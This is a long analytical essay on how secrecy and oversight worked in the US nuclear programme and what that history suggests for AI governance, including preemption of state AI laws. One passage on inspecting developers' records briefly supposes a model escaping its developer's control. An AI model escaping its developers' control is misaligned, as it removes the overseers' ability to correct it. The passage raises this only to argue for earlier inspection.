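The War Department wrote the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced in October 1945 at the Truman administration's request. It would have created a powerful commission whose members the president would have had little power to remove. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* explains that military officers could have held its top two posts under some circumstances. May allowed one day of public hearings, then added a second after scientists protested.

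General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, defended the bill with Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had both helped organise wartime science. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme, they testified that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Bush added that every nation would try to catch up with a force like this one.

Many of the project's scientists disagreed. They had tolerated army secrecy during the war but objected to a peacetime law with prison terms of up to ten years for security violations. Scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, Tennessee, also saw that the commission could use its security rules to hide the policies that people wanted to criticise. That objection applies to any secret programme, whether soldiers or civilians run it.

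Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year. The museum credits the scientists and public pressure, while the Congressional Research Service stresses White House fears that the president would lose authority to the commission. Both probably mattered, so civilian control came about partly because Truman wanted to protect his own power.

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced a replacement bill in December, and Congress amended it and passed it as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The House had wanted one military member on the new commission but, as *Time* reported, gave way to the Senate.

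| | May-Johnson bill (1945) | Atomic Energy Act (1946) |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the programme | A commission and a full-time administrator, possibly an officer | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| The president | Very limited power to remove commissioners | Can remove commissioners for neglect or misconduct, and must approve bomb production every year |
| The armed forces | Possible control through the administrator | A liaison committee that can take disputes to the president through the service secretaries |
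| Congress | No new oversight committee | A joint committee of 18 members with a right to information |
| Maximum penalty for disclosing secrets | Ten years in prison | Death, if the person intended to injure the United States |

The civilian law was the harsher of the two on secrecy. McMahon's first draft would have left basic science free and restricted only technical information. Quist explains in *Security Classification of Information* that Congress could not find a workable line between them, and that news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. Congress therefore created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly everything about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material for power. Such information is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, without any official decision,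 even if its author has never worked for the government. The museum writes that the scientists got the restrictions on sharing knowledge relaxed, which is hard to reconcile with these provisions.

Congress also gave the commission ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly every plant that could make it. The Act cancelled patents on weapons inventions, with compensation. No company could get a licence to use atomic energy commercially until Congress had received a report on that use and had 90 days to respond. Representative Clare Boothe Luce described colleagues who disliked giving five people such dictatorial powers but feared that withholding them would endanger the country.

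### A committee with access to the secrets

Congress's main check on the Atomic Energy Commission was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could subpoena witnesses and hire its own experts, so its members could examine secret evidence themselves. From 1951 the commission also had to give the committee 30 days' notice before sharing restricted data with other countries.

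Most members of Congress could not get basic facts about the nuclear arsenal. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where they were. He found out after joining the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1971, the Congressional Research Service reports. Legislators outside the Joint Committee voted on the arsenal knowing little about it, and relied on the committee's 18 members to tell them if something was wrong.

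Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy were rarely sceptical of the Atomic Energy Commission. In a 1961 study, the scholars Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal found that the committee's essential feature was its sense of mission. After a passive start, its members urged a cautious commission to expand its programmes and defended it against critics elsewhere in Congress. Committee member Craig Hosmer complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which policies the committee decided and which the commission did. By 1976 the campaign group Common Cause was calling the committee a "huckster" for the nuclear industry. Congress abolished it the next year, as worry grew about reactor safety and the spread of nuclear weapons.

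Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could make the executive branch answer its questions, but it had little wish to ask whether the country needed fewer of the nuclear weapons that the Atomic Energy Commission made. The committee's access to secret information was a much weaker check on the weapons programme because its members all wanted the programme to grow.

Civilian custody of the weapons did not last either. Under Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission kept almost the whole stockpile because officials feared the military might use the bombs prematurely. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces held nearly every weapon but still needed presidential authority to use one, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the website The President and the Bomb. The change required no new law, since the 1946 Act already let the president transfer weapons to the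 military.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

In August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb, and Truman told the public on 23 September. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, responded with a memorandum to his colleagues about the "Super", a bomb that would use an atomic explosion to set off fusion in hydrogen. In a *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) said he believed that memorandum had started the debate.

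The commission turned to its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Its members expected the weapon to be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs and to cause damage over hundreds of square miles. None of the eight members present supported an all-out programme. Six wanted the United States to commit unconditionally to not building the weapon, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge.

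The advisers thought it wrong to build a weapon that would slaughter civilians on such a scale, but they answered the security argument too. The six wrote that an American programme would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that the United States could retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its large stock of atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi thought that existing instruments would very probably detect a test, so a pledge would not rest on trust alone. The committee also wanted the government to declassify enough about the bomb for a public statement, but not how it would ignite.

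According to The New York Review of Books, Truman insisted that even the existence of the question stay secret, but a senator accidentally revealed it on television. The senator was Edwin Johnson, co-sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, who was arguing for tighter security at the time.

Senator McMahon, the elected official with most responsibility for oversight, was among the hydrogen bomb's strongest supporters. He argued in a top-secret letter to Truman that catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have it when the United States did not. Three of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed going ahead. The commission told Truman in a memorandum that it could not finally resolve the question itself (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States,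 1949, National Security Affairs*).

On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that the Atomic Energy Commission would continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter of the same date, held in the President's Secretary's Files, he told the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to release no further official information without his approval. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb.

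The formal checks worked largely as Congress designed them. Civilian experts gave frank advice, the Joint Committee took part, and an elected president decided. But voters learned of the decision without hearing the arguments against it, because the advisers' report stayed secret until the 1970s. Keeping the debate secret protected little, since Truman revealed the programme to Moscow when he announced it. The technical details were worth protecting, but the advisers had already proposed leaving them out of the public statement.

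Truman's decision is still disputed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the physicist Herbert York, a former director of an American weapons laboratory, concluded that the advisers' opposition was basically correct. He argued that the United States could have waited for a Soviet hydrogen bomb and still responded in time, relying on powerful atomic bombs until then. The dates partly support his argument. The Americans tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviets did not test a comparable design until November 1955, although they exploded a smaller bomb with some fusion fuel in 1953.

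Andrei Sakharov, one of the Soviet bomb's designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. York and Sakharov could both be right. The Soviet programme might have continued despite American restraint, but without leaving the United States defenceless. In that case, the crash effort gave the country some extra protection but did not avert a disaster.

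In 1954 the commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer was a security risk, and his earlier advice counted against him. Time's *THE OPPENHEIMER CASE* shows the commission's lawyer pressing him on his opposition in 1949. The case also concerned his past Communist associations, but after he lost his clearance, other advisers could see the danger of giving unwelcome advice on a secret programme.

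### What secrecy protected and what it hid

Secrecy had probably helped during the war. In 1940, before the army was involved, American physicists voluntarily withheld a paper showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Quist recounts that German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of.

Secrecy worked less well against the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. The army still ran the American program at the time, so the later move to civilian control cannot explain the leak. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that spying saved the Soviets one or two years. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 the most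 likely date for the first Soviet test, which took place almost four years earlier.

The American monopoly on atomic weapons also achieved less than one might expect. In 1948 a coup brought Czechoslovakia under Moscow's control and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, according to Scientific American. Fear of American bombs may have kept the blockade from becoming a war. But the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union, even though it alone had the most powerful weapon in history for four years. This counts against the idea that whoever gets a technology first gains decisive power over everyone else.

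Officials used the same secrecy to hide information of no obvious use to an enemy. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the programme injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium, almost all without informed consent, to learn how long the body retains it. The results mattered because thousands of workers handled radioactive material. In April 1947, the new civilian commission instructed staff in a memorandum to classify documents on human experiments that might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

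A congressional subcommittee described the injections in 1986, but they attracted wide attention only in 1993, when the journalist Eileen Welsome identified several of the patients in *The Albuquerque Tribune*. President Clinton then appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, which reported in 1995 that the government had sponsored nearly 4,000 such experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most involved small tracer doses that probably did no harm, and researchers had published many of them openly. The advisory committee found that in other cases officials had kept information secret to avoid embarrassment and legal liability. The Joint Committee had for 30 years had the legal power to demand those documents, but Congress abolished it long before most Americans heard of the plutonium injections.

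In 1979 the government used the born-classified rule against the press, suing to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. According to a House committee report on govinfo, the government claimed it could censor even information from public sources if combining it created a grave enough danger. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build the bomb faster, and he put the right to life ahead of freedom of the press. He was accepting the security-first argument, although the danger in this case was more specific than the ones its supporters usually name. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information.

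### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a warhead to the United States. The following August, American intelligence agencies jointly estimated that the Soviets could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. The United States planned to have far fewer by then, and politicians began to warn of a "missile gap".

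In June 1961 the agencies still credited the Soviets with 50 to 100 launchers. In September, after studying new photographs from Corona, a secret satellite programme, they cut the figure to between 10 and 25. Historians now usually put the number of operational launchers at four, compared with the 500 that had been forecast for 1961. The United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles by then, so the gap was in America's favour.

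The 1958 estimate described what the Soviets had the technical and industrial ability to do, but politicians and journalists often repeated it as a prediction. Soviet leaders built very few of their first missile, which was huge and slow to fuel, and waited for better ones.

Several people gained from the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Symington, a former air force secretary who also wanted the Democratic nomination, had been warning about it for years. The air force and its contractors had a stronger case for new missiles. Even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, benefited for a time, because Western fears made his boasts credible. President Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs that gave him reason to doubt the gap, but he would not reveal them and so could not fully answer his critics.

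In February 1961, within weeks of taking office, Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap. The administration still expanded the missile programme, and the country ended up with 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Secret satellites had revealed the error, so the episode is hardly an argument against all secrecy in intelligence. But voters had chosen a president partly on the basis of a number that officials had reason to doubt and would not correct.

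### Dahl's objection to guardians

The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought nuclear weapons had exposed a wider failure of democracy. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he used the word "guardianship" for Plato's idea that a small group with superior knowledge and character should rule. He argued that Americans had never voted for guardianship but lived under something close to it on nuclear strategy. A patient who lets a surgeon operate has delegated a decision and can choose another surgeon next time. Citizens had no such power over nuclear policy, because they had never controlled it.

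Dahl argued that guardians would need to know which ends are worth pursuing, to care about those ends more than their own interests, and to have the technical knowledge to achieve them. Weapons experts have some of the technical knowledge, usually in one narrow field. A physicist can estimate the area a bomb would destroy, but cannot use physics to decide how many civilians a country may threaten to kill to prevent a war. Strategists also have to judge risks that nobody can measure, such as the chance that leaders lose control of a crisis. Even people who begin with good character may lose it once nobody can remove them.

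The events of 1949 support the case for expert control. Unelected scientists asked for restraint and public explanation, while the senator in charge of oversight pressed for the hydrogen bomb. More popular control might have produced the same decision sooner. Experts can also act when there is no time to consult anyone, since a president may have only minutes to respond to a missile attack. They can study facts that no government could publish without helping an enemy, such as how many missiles the other side has, so they may be better judges than voters of how many to build.

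Speed matters much less in deciding which weapons to develop than in using them. Truman took four months to decide whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. He could not have settled the matter by deferring to experts, because they disagreed. Edward Teller and other eminent physicists firmly supported the bomb despite equally firm opposition from Oppenheimer's committee, and much of their disagreement was about morality and Soviet intentions. The missile gap shows that experts' estimates can also mislead the public when politicians repeat them and nobody outside the government can check them.

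Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) addressed how ordinary citizens could learn enough to decide such things. It proposed a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand people, chosen by lot, who would study one issue for about a year with help from experts and then announce their conclusions. In 1949 such a group could have considered the choice the advisers wanted to put before the public. It would have struggled to assess the missile gap without security clearances, and giving a thousand randomly chosen people access to satellite photographs would have been risky.

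### A Manhattan Project for AI

Some people now want to organise AI the way the United States organised its nuclear weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment firm, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take over the most advanced AI work by 2027 or 2028. He expected the best researchers to move into secure facilities, and the companies to work with the government somewhat as defence contractors do. He thought no start-up could protect such systems from Chinese spies or be trusted to command them. He trusted the military chain of command and the checks in the American constitution to provide oversight more than he trusted a company's board.

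The Atomic Energy Act gives him some support, because Congress imposed controls that a private company would probably not have imposed on itself, but it did so a year after Hiroshima. During the Manhattan Project, congressional oversight had consisted largely of four chairmen approving a hidden budget. Anyone who copied the wartime project would reproduce its secrecy and speed, and would have to add the civilian commission and the Joint Committee separately.

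In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published an annual report whose first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. The commission wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defense secretary to give their supplies top priority. The recommendation did not include an independent inspector, a safety test, a condition for stopping or any new way for Congress to monitor the spending.

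The historical comparison is weakest on ownership. In 1946 the government already owned the bombs, the plants and most of the knowledge, so Congress was mainly moving property from one agency to another. Private companies own today's leading models, and under the commission's plan they would receive public money without necessarily giving up control. The 1946 Act required contractors who produced fissionable material to report to the Atomic Energy Commission, accept frequent inspections and follow its safety rules. A government AI programme could still attach the same conditions to its contracts.

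Atomic energy also had almost no customers in 1946, so delaying commercial use did little harm at first. In 1954 the atomic energy commissioners asked Congress to let private industry do more. Time quoted their warning that continued government dominance could change American society as much as nuclear power itself. AI companies already sell their models to the public, so a government monopoly on AI would either take those models away from their users or leave much of the dangerous technology in private hands.

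Software is also far easier to copy than a bomb. Inspectors can count plutonium, and only a large industrial plant can produce it. A trained model is a set of files, and other researchers can reproduce many of the ideas behind it. If Congress made AI research secret from birth, it would have to police much ordinary computer science, and foreign researchers could keep publishing. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium because they are scarce and physical, but they have many harmless uses.

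Easy copying makes theft more dangerous too. After Fuchs handed over the bomb's design, Soviet engineers still needed four years and an enormous industrial effort to build one, whereas a rival that obtains a model's stolen files can run the model as soon as it has enough chips. That is a strong reason to guard the files. But a government can keep them secret while publishing what a model can do and why it wants to build a more powerful one, much as Oppenheimer's committee proposed for the hydrogen bomb.

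## Whether accountability weakens democracies in conflict

The history of American nuclear weapons is a single case, but political scientists have used two centuries of wars to test whether answering to the public weakens a country against its enemies. Many supporters of democracy have feared that it does. Alexis de Tocqueville, the nineteenth-century French observer of American democracy, judged democratic governments inferior in foreign affairs, and John F. Kennedy thought them at a disadvantage against systems built for war. If they were right, democracies should lose wars more often than other states.

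### The record since 1815

Democracies have won more than three quarters of the wars they have fought since 1815, according to Reiter and Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002). Their main test uses 197 entries from 66 countries, each recording whether one state won or lost a war, or one phase of a large war. Democracies won 14 of the 15 wars they started (93%) and 12 of the 19 in which they were attacked (63%). Dictatorships won 60% of the wars they started and 34% of those in which they were attacked. States between democracy and dictatorship did about as well as dictatorships. The democratic advantage remained after Reiter and Stam allowed for each side's military strength, allies, terrain and strategy.

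Their first explanation is that elected leaders choose their wars carefully, because voters can remove a leader who starts a losing one. A dictator can often survive defeat by repressing opponents, as Saddam Hussein did after invading Iran and Kuwait. Elected leaders may also judge their chances better, since a free press exposes bad plans and generals can report bad news without fear of punishment. Their second explanation is that soldiers from societies that value the individual show more initiative and better leadership in battle.

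Only the careful choice of wars depends directly on oversight, and oversight works only if the public can see what its leaders are doing. Reiter and Stam argue that when democracies act covertly, they behave more like other states and start doomed ventures. On their account, a government that avoids scrutiny in the name of security loses one source of its success.

### Which wars count

Desch (2002), in *Democracy and Victory*, replied that a country's type of government hardly affects whether it wins wars. He began with a similar count, in which the more democratic side won 36 of 51 wars, or 71%. He then removed wars he considered unfair tests, such as those in which one side was more than twice as strong on most measures or a non-democratic ally supplied most of the winning side's power. He excluded the Second World War in Europe, for example, because the Soviet Union did most of the fighting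 against Germany. The more democratic side won 12 of the remaining 21 wars, or 57%.

Desch's figures suggest that discarding cases changed the certainty of the result more than its size. In a simple model using all 197 entries, the estimated effect of democracy was 0.036, in the units the model uses to predict victory. With only the 34 entries from fair fights, it was again 0.036, but the margin of error more than doubled, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. In a later exchange, *Democracy and Victory* (Choi, Lake and colleagues, 2003), Reiter and Stam also complained that Desch had skewed the result by discarding so many cases.

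Removing mismatches also discards some of the best evidence that democracies choose their wars carefully, since a careful leader picks weak opponents. Desch could fairly answer that beating a weak opponent is little evidence of how a democracy would do against a strong one. That objection matters for AI because the United States cannot choose a weaker rival than China.

He also calculated that democracy had one of the smallest effects on an attacker's chance of winning. Each extra point on the democracy scale added about 0.027 to the probability, compared with 1.48 for each unit of the state's own military power. But a point is only one-twentieth of the democracy scale, which runs from −10 to 10, while a unit of power is the difference between having none and all of the warring states' combined strength. Moving from one end of the democracy scale to the other would add roughly 0.5, which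 is a large effect.

Desch's point about wealth is harder to answer. Rich, well-educated countries with secure borders and strong allies are more likely to become democracies, and they are also more likely to win wars. Britain has won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648, although for most of that time few British people could vote. France, with less secure borders, won 18 of 31. Britain, Israel and the United States account for about 56% of the entries for the most democratic states and 75% of those states' victories, so democracies' tendency to win wars may owe a lot to the circumstances of these three countries.

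Reiter and Stam tested wealth and solidarity between democracies as explanations for why democracies win wars, and rejected both. But allies may matter for other reasons. Graham, Gartzke and Fariss argue in *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* that democracies win because they fight in larger and more powerful coalitions. If so, their record in war owes more to their allies than to their legislatures.

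The most damaging challenge came from Downes (2009), who reanalysed Reiter and Stam's data in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies* after changing two of their choices. Reiter and Stam had left draws out of their main test and analysed them separately, while Downes counted draws as a third outcome. They had also classed every state as either an attacker or a target, even if it joined a war already under way. Downes put these joiners in a third group.

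Both changes have a good rationale. A leader who starts only winnable wars should avoid a long stalemate as well as a defeat, so a draw counts against the theory. If, for example, democracies had started five more wars and drawn all of them, their success rate as attackers would have fallen from 14 in 15 (93%) to 14 in 20 (70%). A state that joins a war already under way has seen how it is going, so its victory is weaker evidence of foresight than an attacker's.

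With draws and joiners included, democracies still won somewhat more often than other states, whether they attacked, defended or joined, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Reiter and Stam replied that Downes should have separated dictatorships from states between dictatorship and democracy, which they thought performed worst. In the *H-Diplo/ISSF Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), Downes reported that he had tested for this pattern and that a curved relationship explained the outcomes no better than a straight line.

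The Vietnam War was one of the draws. Downes argues that President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers escalated it in 1965 expecting a long and costly stalemate. Johnson feared that withdrawal would cause a backlash and destroy his domestic programme, so electoral pressure pushed him towards a war he doubted he could win. He also kept the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of crucial discussions and misled them. The case is evidence against the idea that voters always make leaders cautious, but it does not suggest that better scrutiny would have done harm.

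Downes also doubts that voters punish defeat as reliably as the theory requires. He cites the political scientist Hein Goemans, who found that losing a war did not make leaders more likely to lose office by regular means such as elections. The Miller Center's *Democracies have an edge in fighting wars* treats the political decline of Johnson and George W. Bush as a warning to their successors. But Bush won re-election in 2004, more than a year after invading Iraq.

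Downes's argument about draws is stronger than Reiter and Stam's, and the evidence that democracy itself helps states win wars is weaker than they first claimed. But the security-first argument depends on democracies doing worse in war, and neither Downes nor Desch found that they do. Desch explicitly rejects the pessimists' view that democracies are especially bad at fighting.

This evidence does not show that oversight is harmless in conflict. Wealth and allies could be making up for a disadvantage that oversight creates. Democracies also suspend some of their checks in wartime. Britain, for example, held no general election between 1935 and 1945. And a country's democracy score is a poor guide to how closely its legislature watches the armed forces. The Strategy Bridge's *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* (2023) found that oversight varied widely among parliamentary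 systems and among presidential ones, depending in large part on which committees a legislature had and how far the executive controlled them. A better test would compare democracies that have strong oversight with those that do not.

### Opening the files afterwards

Michael Colaresi, an American political scientist, made that comparison. He started from a problem Reiter had also recognised. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter, 2010), Reiter conceded that secrecy "poses a real dilemma" for his theory, because a surprise attack may need secrecy to succeed, but planning it in secret removes the debate that is supposed to prevent foolish wars.

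Colaresi's book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) describes the dilemma more generally. A government needs to hide some plans from its enemies, but it can use the same powers to hide incompetence or corruption from voters, who cannot tell which it is doing. If they suspect abuse, they may refuse to support a sound policy, but trusting the government blindly encourages abuse.

His solution is retrospective oversight, which lets a government keep a secret while it is useful and gives others the power to examine it later. An official who expects investigators to read the file has a reason to behave well now. Voters who know this can support a policy before they see the evidence for it, so the government gains money and public backing without revealing its secrets to its enemies.

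In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) identified three institutions that make retrospective oversight credible: freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislatures with investigative powers, and a free press. He compiled a new dataset of these institutions in democracies. *Democracy Transparency and Secrecy in Crisis*, a later research note, reports the book's findings that democracies with stronger retrospective oversight spent more on their armed forces, had more public support for military action and succeeded more often in international crises.

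These results are more relevant to oversight than the win rates are, and they count against the security-first argument. But a well-run state that its citizens already trust may find it easier both to adopt freedom of information laws and to raise money for defence, so the laws may not explain the higher spending. Higher military spending also shows only that a government can mobilise resources, not that it uses them well. The research note also acknowledges a lack of known evidence that democracies with stronger retrospective oversight keep more secrets in the meantime, as the theory implies they can.

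Later scrutiny also has to be likely enough to worry officials. In a review of Colaresi's book, Helga Hernes, a former head of Norway's parliamentary oversight committee, observes that politicians and citizens in every democracy tend to "abdicate" when it comes to covert operations. Those who do know the secrets sometimes regret this, because they are left to bear the responsibility. Kriner (2009) found that party loyalty was the main obstacle to U.S. congressional oversight of the Iraq war, since a majority has little incentive to investigate a president from its own party. When Congress did investigate, it could move public opinion and pressure the president to change course.

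A more basic objection is that a later investigation cannot undo the harm. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* considers the Senate's 2014 report on the CIA's use of torture, which came out more than a decade after the programme began. Such a report may restrain future presidents, as Colaresi hopes, but the article argues that Congress needs to examine the executive's actions as they happen. Under the secrecy rules for atomic energy, patients injected with plutonium waited even longer to learn the truth.

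### From wars to a race between companies

*Why democracies win more wars than autocracies*, which Stam wrote in the first weeks of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, applies his findings to competition with China and suggests that democracies are well equipped for such contests. But his data concern wars between states, and three differences make it risky to apply them to frontier AI.

The studies measure who won wars, not how quickly countries developed weapons. If a legislature delayed a new aircraft by two months and its country still won the war, the data would not show the delay. The same delay could matter a great deal to a country whose AI lead is only several months. The win rates therefore cannot show whether a particular safety test is too slow, and a supporter of the security-first argument could accept all of Reiter and Stam's findings and still object to that test.

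Private companies also make many of the important decisions about AI. Voters can remove a president who starts a disastrous war, but not a chief executive who releases a dangerous model. Shareholders can, though they may approve of a risk that would mostly harm other people. The American Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies rather than companies, and it exempts trade secrets that agencies hold. AI developers would face incentives like those that are supposed to make elected leaders careful only if a law created them, such as by imposing liability for harm or giving a regulator access to company records.

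Finally, a leader can decide not to start a war, but a government that stays out of an AI race may find that its rival continues anyway. Careful choice still matters, because governments and companies decide which AI abilities to develop, how much to spend on them and when to release the results. They can make those decisions badly if nobody is free to tell them that the rival is further behind than they think. The benefit of hearing bad news probably applies to AI better than any figure for how often democracies win wars.

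Colaresi's idea is easier to adapt, provided the review comes much sooner. Developers replace their models within months, so an investigation that takes ten years would examine systems nobody uses any more. A law could require a company to keep complete records of its safety tests and let cleared inspectors open them within weeks of a release. This would take some of the developer's staff time but would not delay the model, and the inspectors could protect technical secrets while telling the public whether the company had been honest. Such a review would work well for mistakes that a company can correct by changing or withdrawing a model. If the danger is that a rival steals the model's files, or that the model escapes its developer's control, inspectors would have to see the evidence before the damage was done, and the developer might have to wait for them.

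## The attempt to bar US states from regulating AI

State legislatures, not Congress, have written the American laws that come closest to giving outsiders access to AI developers' records. Legislation in California, New York and Illinois calls for the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Since 2025 the Trump administration, its allies in Congress and much of the technology industry have tried to override state AI laws. They argue that the United States cannot stay ahead of China if its developers have to comply with fifty states' laws. They cite the general threat of losing the American lead rather than any particular Chinese weapon or attack.

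### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. One clause would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law aimed specifically at AI for ten years. Its supporters warned that without the clause the country would lose an AI arms race to China, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause.

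The clause was an example of preemption, in which a federal law or action overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress often preempts state law, as it does for aircraft safety, but it usually replaces state rules with national ones, which this clause did not do. Trump had already rescinded the federal order on safety reporting, so unless Congress acted later, the largest developers would have gone a decade without binding American rules written specifically for them.

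Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the effort in the Senate, rewrote the moratorium so that states regulating AI would risk losing federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for musicians whose voices AI can imitate, then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The margin makes senators' rejection of the China argument look firmer than it was. Blackburn's objections were about children, artists and privacy, and once the compromise collapsed, supporters had nothing to gain by voting to keep a clause that was going to fail. Cruz himself voted to remove it. A second attempt, attached to that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

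A ten-year ban was hard to reconcile with the reason for it. Even Anthropic, which wants a longer American lead, hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. The ban would have spanned several generations of models and two presidential elections, and the clause set no condition for returning states' powers sooner.

### The case for one rulebook

Supporters of preemption have a better argument than the moratorium suggests. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose case appears in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company with hundreds of lawyers can keep track of these bills and laws, but a start-up with ten employees may decide not to sell in the strictest states. Chinese companies, meanwhile, answer to one national government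 that can quickly change a rule that is holding them back.

There is also a democratic argument for a single national law. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training in practice also applies to the models sold in Texas, whose voters do not elect California's legislature.

Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, combined these points in June 2026 when she said the country should not "regulate ourselves into falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports. Vice President JD Vance had made a broader version of the argument at a summit in Paris in February 2025, when he said excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" just as it was taking off.

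CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster. The figure depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also has little to do with frontier developers, since a hospital deciding whether to buy a scheduling tool is unlikely to care whether OpenAI has to publish a safety plan.

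The hospital might care about a law like the one Colorado passed in 2024. It would have made institutions that use AI for important decisions assess their systems for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and let them appeal. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supports safety rules for frontier developers, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that laws of this kind could help China. He thinks China expects to trail in chips and models and hopes to win by putting AI to work in factories, drones and government, and that paperwork for every US school and small business would make it easier for China to win this way. Anthropic has likewise warned that China could make up for weaker models through faster adoption.

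The China argument is therefore more persuasive against rules on using AI than against rules on building the most powerful models. Even where it is persuasive, it supports having one set of national rules rather than no rules.

### What the executive order achieved

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which described the United States as in a race with adversaries for supremacy and state regulation as an obstacle. It directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

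A president can sue a state or try to withhold money from it, but cannot repeal its laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, raised that objection within days. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal consumer protection rules would override conflicting state laws. EPIC replied that the commission has no such power either. By the end of November, neither the task force nor the commission had obtained a court ruling that settled the matter.

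Even without a ban, the administration got results in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's AI law, and the state rewrote it before any court ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement in May 2026. It relies mainly on notifying people, and EPIC complained that it drops many important safety and testing requirements.

In Utah the White House opposed a bill by a fellow Republican, Doug Fiefia, a state representative who used to work at Google. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)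 reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

These two successes probably differed in how much they helped the US compete with China. Colorado's new law may let businesses there adopt AI faster, though with some harm to people whom a faulty system turns down for a job or a loan. Blocking the Utah bill can't have helped developers much, because they already had to do most of the same things in California.

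New York and Illinois still enacted frontier AI laws after Trump signed his order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's, the RAISE Act, later that month, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

### What the surviving laws require and cost

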